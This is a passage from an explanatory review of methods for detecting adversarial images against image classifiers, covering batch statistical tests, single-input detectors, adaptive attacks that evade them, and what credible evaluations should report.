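| Purification | 90.2 | 55.8 | 70.7 | 42.2 |

The attacker took the whole defence into account, and for DAD the table shows the result of the more damaging of two attacks. The attacker still gets about a third of the CIFAR-10 images mislabelled.

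The comparison favours DAD in that its batches were either entirely clean or entirely adversarial, which are the easiest to tell apart with the MMD. The other defences handle each image separately, so the rest of the batch does not affect their results.

A further experiment on CIFAR-10 separates the effects of the detector and the denoiser. When the denoiser processed every batch, accuracy was 85.1% on clean images and 71.8% on attacked ones. Adding the detector, which lets clean images skip the denoiser, raised accuracy on clean images to 94.2% but lowered it on attacked ones to 67.5%. On these figures, the detector improves overall accuracy as long as fewer than about 68% of batches are adversarial, which should be true of almost any service.

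By these figures, a false alarm also does less harm if the batch is cleaned rather than discarded. A clean batch loses about nine percentage points of accuracy when it goes through the denoiser. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, cleaning adds four or five wrong labels per 1,000 clean queries, while discarding loses 50 queries.

Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold using validation data, settling on 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for ImageNet-1K. On CIFAR-10, any value from 0.05 to 0.7 gave nearly the same accuracy against attacks that limit how much any pixel can change. But on ImageNet-1K, raising the threshold from 0.025 to 0.030 cut accuracy on attacked images from 53.8% to 0.5%, because the adversarial batches then passed as clean and reached the unprotected classifier.

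### What happens in mixed and small batches

The same failure can occur when clean queries dilute an attack. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of adversarial images in CIFAR-10 batches. Accuracy over all images was 91.2% when 10% were adversarial, 81.8% at 30% and 67.5% at 100%. They explain that the detector is likely to treat the entire batch as clean when most of the images are clean.

The 91.2% mostly reflects accuracy on clean images, because attacked images make up only a tenth of the batch. If the clean images kept their usual accuracy of 94.2%, about 65% of the adversarial ones received the right label. That is surprisingly high for images that mostly skipped the denoiser. The likely reason is that the attack was designed to get past the denoiser, which made it less effective against the classifier alone. An attacker who expects the batch to pass as clean can target the classifier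 directly. Even if that attack made the classifier mislabel every adversarial image, overall accuracy would still be 84.7%.

Small batches cause problems too. Zhang and colleagues tried batches of 10 to 110 clean images and found that accuracy stabilised only above about 100 images, so they used batches of 100 throughout. They also added the defence to adversarially trained classifiers. For one of these, TRADES, the defence raised accuracy on fully adversarial batches by 1.1 percentage points with 25 images per batch and by 4.8 points with the largest batches they tried.

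A live service therefore has to hold queries until a batch is full. The computation is fast. A single graphics card processed all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 32 seconds, or about a third of a second per batch of 100. But at one query per second, the first query in each batch waits more than a minute and a half for its answer, and at one query per minute it waits more than an hour and a half. Zhang and colleagues suggest using smaller batches when traffic is slow, which shortens the wait but makes the detector less reliable. The delay hardly matters for a team cleaning data before training a model on it.

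## Single-input detectors against an attacker who knows them

Grosse and colleagues' batch test could not pick out the adversarial inputs, so they also trained a classifier to recognize them. They hypothesized that if a test can detect the difference between clean and adversarial inputs, a model can probably learn it. The hypothesis depends on the model generalizing to adversarial examples it has not seen.

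A test can detect a shift over 100 inputs that is far too small to classify any one of them, so detecting adversarial batches doesn't guarantee detecting single adversarial inputs. But training can find a better score than the one the batch test used. The detector worked very well on the attacks it was trained on, though it failed when an attacker took it into account.

### An extra class for adversarial examples

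The method adds one output to the classifier, which Grosse and colleagues call the outlier class:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on clean inputs.
2. Make adversarial examples against it from the training data.
3. Train a new classifier on both kinds of input. Two-thirds of each training batch are clean inputs with their usual labels, and one-third are adversarial examples that all carry the label "outlier".

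For MNIST's handwritten digits, the new classifier has ten outputs for the digits and an eleventh for outliers, and the defender rejects any image that the classifier assigns to the outlier class. Accuracy on clean images fell slightly, from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%, and the classifier assigned about 0.5% of clean images to the outlier class.

They then attacked the new classifier directly. It flagged more than 99% of FGSM images at every perturbation size of 0.2 or above, and 84% of JSMA images. It assigned the wrong digit to nearly all the remaining JSMA images.

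Part of the gap between the two attacks probably comes from their different objectives. FGSM raises the loss on the correct label, which it can do equally well by pushing an image into the outlier class or towards a wrong digit. The JSMA tests always targeted a digit. The detector's near-perfect result on FGSM is therefore against an attack that had full access to the model but was not designed to avoid detection.

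Results on the other two datasets were mixed. On the medical data, a small neural network with an outlier class let through 0.7% of the strongest FGSM inputs, but logistic regression let through 87%. On the Android apps, the outlier class did not stop either attack, but it raised the average number of features JSMA changed per app from 2.3 to 5.8, which Grosse and colleagues count as making the attack harder.

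### The outlier class under a stronger attack

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the detector in 2017 and trained it on adversarial examples from their own attack. When the attacker ignored the detector, it flagged 98.5% of new adversarial images on MNIST and labelled half of the rest correctly, so fewer than 1% of the attacks succeeded.

Every attack succeeded when the attacker took the detector into account. The average L2 distance between an image and its altered version rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. If the change were spread evenly over the 784 pixels, each pixel would shift by about 21 brightness steps instead of about 19.

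Hiding the detector's parameters didn't help much either. Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, generated adversarial images using a detector trained on one half, and tested them on a detector trained on the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, the same rate as against classifiers with no outlier class, and the average distance rose from 5.1 to 5.3.

On CIFAR-10's colour photographs, the detector was already poor against an attacker who ignored it. When it flagged 70% of adversarial images, it also flagged 40% of clean ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 queries, ten of them adversarial, it would correctly flag seven and falsely flag 396.

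Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors and evaded them all. Five are in the table. Gong and colleagues trained a separate network to label images clean or adversarial, while Metzen and colleagues trained one on the classifier's inner layers. Feinman and colleagues designed two detectors, one using kernel density and the other dropout. With no detector to evade, the average distance between an adversarial image and its original was 2.05 on MNIST and 0.169 on CIFAR-10.

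| Detector | Dataset | Flagged when the attacker ignores it | Average distance when the attacker evades it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier class | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.26 |
| Separate network | MNIST | 98% | 2.31 |
| Network on inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% false alarms | 0.227 |
| Kernel density | MNIST | effective, no rate given | 3.81 |
| Dropout | MNIST | 75% | 3.68 |
| Dropout | CIFAR-10 | 95% | 1.1 |

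The dropout detector was the hardest to evade. It runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flags an image if the outputs vary too much. Evading it on MNIST required changes that people might begin to notice, but on CIFAR-10 the changes were still invisible.

A failed adaptive attack is weak evidence of robustness. In Carlini and Wagner's first attempt, the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images. After they fixed a flaw in their attack, the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

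These results show that a detector can have a detection rate of 98.5% against a strong attack and still give no protection once the same attack accounts for the detector. They are from 2017 and cover early detectors on small images, so they don't show that every later detector fails.

### Adversarial images that look more typical than their originals

The kernel-density detector is a close relative of the MMD test applied to a batch of one. It takes the activations of the classifier's last hidden layer and computes the image's average Gaussian similarity to the training images of one class, the class that the classifier predicts. It flags the image if the average is low. (The formula as Carlini and Wagner print it lacks the minus sign that makes similarity fall with distance, evidently a misprint.)

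The idea is sensible because an altered cat image that the classifier labels "dog" should have features unlike those of real dog images. On MNIST, the features of adversarial images did differ, and the detector caught attacks that were not designed to evade it.

On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner compared each test image's score with that of its closest adversarial version. The adversarial image scored higher in 80% of cases, which means that, by this measure, it was more typical of the wrong class than the original was of the correct one. This happened even though the attack did not take the detector into account.

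A defender could reverse the rule and flag images that look too typical, but the comparison is between each image and its own altered version, so it doesn't show how well a single threshold would separate clean images from altered ones. Among clean images, the reversed detector would flag the best examples of each class first. The direction of the difference also varies between datasets, so the defender would have to learn it from known attacks.

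A single-input detector of this kind has to assume in advance what an adversarial example looks like. Batch tests do not depend on the direction of the shift in the same way. The MMD, for example, responds to any shift in the features that its kernel can detect, whether the queries become more or less typical.

### What the detector had learned

Let A₁ be the distribution of examples from the attack used in training. Training finds a set B of inputs to flag that contains nearly everything from A₁ and almost nothing from the clean distribution P. An attacker who uses another method produces examples from a different distribution, A₂. Neither the training nor a batch test that separates P from A₁ determines how much of A₂ falls inside B.

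When Grosse and colleagues trained a classifier's outlier class on FGSM images alone, the classifier flagged only 9.6% of JSMA images and assigned a wrong digit to the other 90.4%. When they trained it on JSMA images instead, it flagged 96.6% of FGSM images at ε = 0.275. They called the asymmetry surprising and left it for further work.

Detectors therefore generalize to some extent. Carlini and Wagner also found that detectors trained on attacks that accept any wrong label could catch attacks that aim for a particular one. But a detector that misses nine in ten JSMA images has not learned a property that every adversarial example must have.

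Within a given perturbation budget, a photograph has a vast number of altered versions that the classifier mislabels, and each attack finds only a few. The classifier mislabels all of them by definition, but checking for that requires the true label, which the defender doesn't have. Other traits they share may come from how the attack searches or from the dataset, as the grey borders of attacked MNIST digits did.

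The average detection rate is also the wrong measure when the attacker can choose which version of an image to use. Suppose that 0.75% of an image's adversarial versions both pass the detector and get a wrong label, roughly the share that got past the outlier class. If an attacker has 400 independent versions of that image, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.9925⁴⁰⁰, or about 95%. An attack designed for the detector can do better still, because it doesn't have to rely on luck. A robust detector has to catch every harmful version within the budget.

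### Turning a robust detector into a robust classifier

Tramèr showed how demanding that requirement is. He defines a detector as a classifier that can also answer "reject", as the one with the outlier class does. It is robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered image within ε of x. Rejecting the clean image counts as a failure, so a detector can't pass by rejecting everything.

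From such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that always gives a label. For an image z, which an attacker may have altered, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on z. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects z, search all images within ε/2 of z for one that the detector does not reject, and use the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust on a clean photograph of a cat at ε = 8/255, and an attacker changes each pixel value by up to 4 brightness steps. If the detector labels the altered image, the label is correct, and the classifier answers "cat". If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches for an accepted image within 4 steps. At least one exists, because the original photograph is within that distance and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image first, but that image is within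 4 steps of the altered one and so within 8 steps of the original, where the detector gives no wrong labels, so the classifier still answers "cat".

The new classifier is therefore robust at distance ε/2 on every image where the detector is robust at ε. Its accuracy on clean images is at least as high as the detector's.

Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. Flipping one or two bits never turns one valid message into the other, so a receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, but it can correct only one.

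The halving matters because detection is possible at distances where classification is not. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every digit into the same grey square. No classifier can recover the digit from that square, but a detector can reject it. At ε = 0.25, black and white pixels remain distinguishable.

The search makes the construction useless in practice. Each of the 3,072 colour values has nine possible settings, from 4 steps down to 4 steps up, so there can be about 10²⁹³¹ images to check. Gradient methods can look for an accepted image without trying them all, but they aren't guaranteed to find one.

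Tramèr also proves that, conversely, a defender can turn a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects any image if the classifier's label changes anywhere within ε/2 of it. This also requires an impractical search, and the detector may lose accuracy by rejecting clean images on which the classifier isn't robust. Apart from the computation and the factor of two, robust detection and robust classification are equally hard.

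### Using the reduction to check published claims

Tramèr argues that nobody knows how to turn extra computation into robustness, and that lack of data seems to be the obstacle. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but it does much worse on new ones. The classifier built from a detector is slow, but it needs no more training data than the detector did, so a strong claim about detection should be as surprising as the equivalent claim about classification.

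He applied this check to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only separate error rates, he used the bound

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false-alarm rate + miss rate + ordinary classification error).

He then compared the result with the accuracy of the best available classifier at half the distance. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claim implied a classifier better than any then known. The table gives five examples, including Lee and colleagues' detector, which uses the Mahalanobis distance; Raghuram and colleagues', which its designers tested against adaptive attacks; and Roth and colleagues', which is one of the two exceptions.

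| Detector | Dataset | Distance ε | Accuracy implied by the claim | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | 0.5 (L∞) | at least 98% | 94% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 (L2) | at least 43% | 36% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 (L∞) | at least 81% | 59% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 (L2) | at least 56% | 10% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (L∞) | at least 66% | 79% |

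The fourth row suggests that even an adaptive test can overstate a detector's robustness. Raghuram and colleagues attacked their detector using knowledge of how it works, and reported a miss rate of at most 19% and a false-alarm rate of at most 20%. Subtracting these and a 5% ordinary error rate from 100% leaves a robust accuracy of at least 56%, compared with 10% for the best classifier. On MNIST, they allowed changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could replace one digit with a real picture of another. Tramèr concludes that their attack was probably too weak.

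The check doesn't prove that any of these detectors fails. One of them could be a breakthrough that its designers overlooked, although Tramèr thinks this unlikely for simple methods based on standard statistical tests. He also treats results on a few fixed attacks as claims about every attack within the distance, so the theorem doesn't contradict a paper that claims only to catch FGSM.

Defences with mathematical guarantees give some independent support, because a weak attack can't inflate their accuracy figures. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier in his comparison had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at distance 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. At twice those distances, the figures were 33% and 32%. In both cases the detector covered about twice the distance at almost the same accuracy, as the theorem predicts.

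### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Papers still report high detection rates on fixed attacks. In *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison*, Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas (2025) use two copies of a classifier, one retrained on compressed images. Compression removes part of an adversarial perturbation. In both copies, they measure how far each image's features lie from those of every class. They flag the image if the two sets of distances differ by more than a threshold.

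They tried seven attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and 50 classes of ImageNet, and the detector flagged between 97% and 100% of the attacked images in every combination. They call the method attack-agnostic because it needs no examples of attacks for training, unlike the outlier class. But none of the attacks was designed to keep the two networks in agreement, so the results apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the detector.

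They also chose the CIFAR-10 threshold so that every clean image passed, apparently using the same 10,000 test images on which they report results. The false-alarm rate on new images could be higher.

Another of their results suggests that the detector responds to the perturbation rather than to any misclassification it causes. With FGSM at ε = 0.02, the ordinary network still labelled 63% of the altered CIFAR-10 images correctly. If the detection experiment used the same setting, the detector flagged all of those images too. It would then be detecting a trace of how FGSM changes pixels, and an attacker may be able to fool the classifier without leaving that trace.

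Tramèr's check gives a similar reason for caution. Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas report two different accuracies for clean CIFAR-10 images, 91.4% and 85.6%. If the FGSM result held for all attacks at ε = 0.02, with no misses and no false alarms, it would imply a classifier with a robust accuracy of at least 86% at ε = 0.01, or about 2.6 brightness steps. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 85% at 2 steps and 79% at 4. The excess is modest, and classifiers may have improved since then, but a claim this close to the limit needs an adaptive test.

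Zhou and colleagues consider two other recent single-input detectors, EPS-AD and PFD, under adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. EPS-AD uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, so that it doesn't depend on a particular classifier or attack. Citing earlier work, they describe this approach as vulnerable to adaptive attacks on diffusion models. In an appendix, they compare PFD with their own batch test, USAD, under an adaptive version of the Carlini-Wagner attack.

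They leave single-input detectors out of their main experiments because these detectors do not explicitly control false alarms. Ranking each input's score against the scores of clean images would provide that control, but it would not stop an attacker from lowering the score.

Comparisons such as the one with PFD also need care, because a batch test's detection rate is the share of batches it detects, while a single-input detector's is the share of images. The batch test can have the higher rate simply because it pools evidence from many images.

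## Batch tests against an attacker who knows them

Most detection rates for batch tests come from attacks designed only to fool a classifier. Such an experiment shows that one attack's images have a different distribution from clean images, but security requires that every attack that fools the classifier leave a difference the test can detect.

An experiment with PGD shows that the distribution of PGD's images differs from the clean distribution in a way the test responds to. But the attacker can choose a different distribution, so a secure test needs the difference to be large enough to detect for every distribution of successful adversarial examples within the perturbation budget. Tramèr's reduction from robust detection to robust classification covers only single inputs, so it doesn't settle whether a secure batch test is possible.

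In ordinary experiments, detection usually gets easier as the budget grows, because attacks such as PGD tend to use all of it. A fully informed attacker can choose to use less, so a larger budget can only lower the detection rate or leave it unchanged. Every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the best evasion at 8/255 is at least as good as the best at 4/255.

### An altered dog with the features of a real cat

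Late-layer features helped against ordinary attacks because an attacker has to move them to change the label, but they help less against an attacker who knows the test, because they determine the label. If a photograph of a dog is altered to have the same features as a real cat, the classifier labels it "cat", and a test that uses only those features can't distinguish it from the cat. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's attack came close to this even though it wasn't designed to. Most of its images looked more typical of the wrong class than the originals did of the right one.

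To pass a batch test, the attacker also has to match the variety of clean images. Fifty dog images altered to have the features of the same cat image would be too alike, and variance discrepancy (VD), which compares the spread of the features, would flag them. But if the features of the altered images have the same distribution as those of clean images, VD and the MMD on those features are both zero for any kernel.

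The perturbation budget may prevent an attacker from matching clean features this closely. If an attack can barely push images across a decision boundary, their features will cluster near the boundary, where clean images are rare. How far past the boundary an attacker can push them depends on the network and the budget.

SAMMD, the MMD test with a trained kernel, also uses pixels. Its kernel multiplies feature similarity by pixel similarity, so it can respond to a mismatch between the two. Suppose that a batch is half cats and half dogs, and that an attack gives every cat the features of a dog and every dog the features of a cat. Let the average feature similarity be 0.7 within a class and 0.2 between classes, and let the average pixel similarity be 0.14 and 0.13. The squared MMD on features alone is then zero. If feature and pixel similarity are otherwise unrelated, the squared MMD with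 the product of the two is

(0.7 − 0.2) × (0.14 − 0.13) = 0.005.

That is far smaller than the squared MMD of 1.0 between cats and dogs on features alone. The pixels add little because they hardly distinguish the classes.

Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) is the part of USAD that measures how features respond to added noise. It is harder for an attacker to evade, because the attacker has to match that response as well as the features.

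### The dispute over SAMMD

Gao and colleagues argued that SAMMD is hard to target because it trains its kernel on part of the incoming data, after the attacker has chosen the images. They therefore aimed their adaptive attacks at a version with a fixed kernel and then ran SAMMD on the resulting images. One attack lowered only the criterion that SAMMD's training maximizes, the squared MMD divided by its variation. The other also raised the classifier's loss.

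SAMMD detected images from both attacks. The first attack's images fooled the classifier 89% of the time and the second's 61%, compared with 100% for ordinary adversarial examples. Gao and colleagues concluded that an attacker who tries to evade the test becomes less able to fool the classifier.

These percentages are surprising because the attack that ignored the classifier fooled it more often than the attack that tried to fool it. Clean images already score close to zero on the criterion, so it isn't obvious why lowering the score would make the classifier err, unless the attack started from images that were already adversarial. The second attack's two goals may have interfered with each other. If so, its failure is weak evidence about what a better search would find.

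The argument about retraining is also weaker than it looks. Retraining can defeat an attack that exploits one particular bandwidth, but it leaves the features fixed. If the features of the adversarial images match those of clean images, no bandwidth can reveal a difference between them, and SAMMD has only the faint signal from the pixels. A success rate of 61% doesn't hinder an attacker much if they have a copy of the classifier and can discard the failures before sending anything.

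Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022) found in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* that an adaptive attack could fool the classifier while reducing SAMMD's detection rate to about 1% at 100 samples. That is below the 5% allowed for false alarms, so SAMMD was no more likely to flag these images than clean ones. This result outweighs the earlier failed attacks, at least for batches of that size, because one counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all attacks.

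Other two-sample tests share SAMMD's weakness. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, studied six kinds, including the MMD with Gaussian and deep kernels. Small changes to one sample made the tests miss real differences, such as that between a set of cats and a set of dogs. Running several tests together sometimes helped against an attack aimed at one kind of test, but almost always failed against an attack aimed at all of them. Training the kernel on attacked samples improved detection considerably. The attacker in this study has an easier task than one who must also fool a classifier, so the results show that two-sample tests can be fragile but don't measure how well they detect adversarial examples.

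### Two attacks on USAD

Zhou and colleagues tested USAD, which combines VD and PCD, against an attacker with full access to the classifier and the detector. They modified PGD to raise the classifier's loss while lowering the test statistic, with a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10. They aimed each attack at the statistic of the test being evaluated. The table shows the share of fully adversarial batches that each test flagged.

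| Test | Attack | 10 queries | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VD | Ordinary PGD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| VD | Adaptive | 0.186 | 0.326 | 0.416 | 0.546 | 0.614 |
| PCD | Ordinary PGD | 0.486 | 0.828 | 0.958 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| PCD | Adaptive | 0.388 | 0.714 | 0.768 | 0.882 | 0.914 |
| USAD | Ordinary PGD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| USAD | Adaptive | 0.818 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

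The adaptive attack lowered VD's detection rate the most, to fewer than one batch in five with ten queries. PCD's rate fell much less. Zhou and colleagues explain that an attack can suppress the change in spread, but that it is harder to make the features stable under noise and still fool the classifier.

Another possible explanation is that PCD is harder to attack with gradient methods. Computing it takes 200 noisy copies of every image, which makes the attack slow and its gradients noisy. Zhou and colleagues also ran their iterative attacks for only five steps, so images that evade PCD may exist even if these attacks didn't find them.

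USAD's detection rate of 0.818 with ten queries is also far higher than that of either component. The combined statistic may be harder to lower, or the attack on it may have been less effective than the attacks on VD and PCD. Running USAD on the images made to evade VD and PCD individually would help distinguish these explanations. The fair measure of USAD's robustness is its lowest detection rate across the three attacks.

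In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues report a second adaptive attack, based on the Carlini-Wagner attack and run for 200 steps. USAD flagged only 44.8% of batches of 50, and PCD flagged 41.5%. PFD, a recent single-input detector, caught none of the images when the attack targeted it.

The two experiments also differ in how much the attacks could change the images. The Carlini-Wagner images differed from their originals by an average L2 distance of 0.072, whereas a budget of 4/255 allows up to 0.87. Smaller changes are usually harder to detect even when the attacker ignores the test. Zhou and colleagues give no detection rate for the same attack without the evasion term, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the attacker's knowledge of the detector.

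In the second experiment, more than half of the informed attacker's batches of 50 passed, although the first experiment alone might suggest that 20 queries are enough to catch such an attacker. An attacker who needs only one window would therefore go unnoticed more often than not. If the results for separate windows were independent, an attacker who filled four would set off at least one alarm 91% of the time, but four clean windows would also do so about 19% of the time.

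Zhou and colleagues designed both attacks themselves, and nobody else seems to have published an evaluation of USAD yet. Independent evaluation matters here because Gao and colleagues also reported that their test withstood their own attacks, and other researchers then found an attack that it missed.

### When a larger batch helps

Zhou and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks can weaken a test on small batches, but that tests on larger batches consistently detect them. Their proof that USAD's power tends to 1 assumes that a difference remains in the spread of the features or in their response to noise, but doesn't show that every attack leaves such a difference.

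In the first experiment, a difference clearly remained. VD's detection rate rose from 19% to 61% as the batch grew from 10 to 50 queries, which is roughly what a small, fixed difference would produce. By a normal approximation, the rate would reach 90% at about 100 queries.

The earlier example with normally distributed scores shows how quickly the required batch grows. The number of inputs is proportional to one over the square of the shift that an attack causes, measured in standard deviations:

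| Shift that remains after evasion | Adversarial inputs needed for 91% detection |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 900 |
| 0.03 | 10,000 |
| 0 | No number is enough |

In the last case, the test flags adversarial batches at the same rate as clean ones, at most α, whatever their size.

Xu and colleagues derive a lower bound on a test's power under attack, which implies that enough data always overcomes the attack. As stated, the bound cannot hold for every attack. Suppose the clean sample is normally distributed with mean 0, the other sample has mean 0.5 and the same spread, and the attacker may change each value by up to 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from every value in the second sample gives it exactly the clean distribution, so no amount of data can reveal the attack.

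The adaptive attack on SAMMD still left a detectable difference between adversarial and clean images. Kaya and colleagues report that the detection rate recovered to 78%, with a false-alarm rate of 4%, when SAMMD had 1,000 adversarial images to test, but it also needed another 1,000 to train its kernel. An attacker who sends only a few hundred images does not give the defender that much data.

The attacker can also dilute the batch with clean queries. If evasion reduces the shift from 0.3 to 0.1 and only one query in five is adversarial, the average score moves by 0.02, and detecting the attack 91% of the time takes about 22,500 queries. Zhou and colleagues' adaptive tests used only fully adversarial batches, so they don't show how USAD performs when an attacker combines evasion with dilution.

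### What a credible evaluation reports

Kaya and colleagues warn that researchers often design adaptive attacks poorly, which makes detectors look more robust than they are. Some of these flaws are easy to spot. Allowing an attacker larger changes or more search steps should not raise the lowest detection rate the attacker can reach. With no limit on the changes, the attacker could replace each photograph of a dog with a clean photograph of a cat, and a batch with the usual mix of classes would be indistinguishable from clean data. If a test still detects an attack with no such limit, the attack is missing evasions that exist.

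An evaluation of a batch test should report at least the following:

- How often the attack fools the classifier, next to how often the test flags the batch. If the operator blocks every flagged batch, an attack that always fools the classifier but sets off the test 80% of the time gets 20% of its images through with a wrong label. An attack that fools the classifier 10% of the time and sets off the test 50% of the time gets only 5% through, even though the test detects it less often. If the experimenters discard images that fail to fool the classifier, they should say how many.
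- Results for several batch sizes. A detection rate that rises with batch size shows that a difference remains. A rate that stays near α could mean that the difference is gone or that it is too small for the batches tested.
- Results for several adversarial fractions, including low ones, with the adaptive attack as well as the ordinary one.
- The false-alarm rate on clean batches at the same threshold and batch size, preferably with clean traffic in its order of arrival.
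- What the attacker knew about the classifier, the network that supplies the features, the test statistic, the reference set and the window length. If the defender trains the kernel on incoming queries, the report should also say whether the attacker could anticipate this and run the same training.
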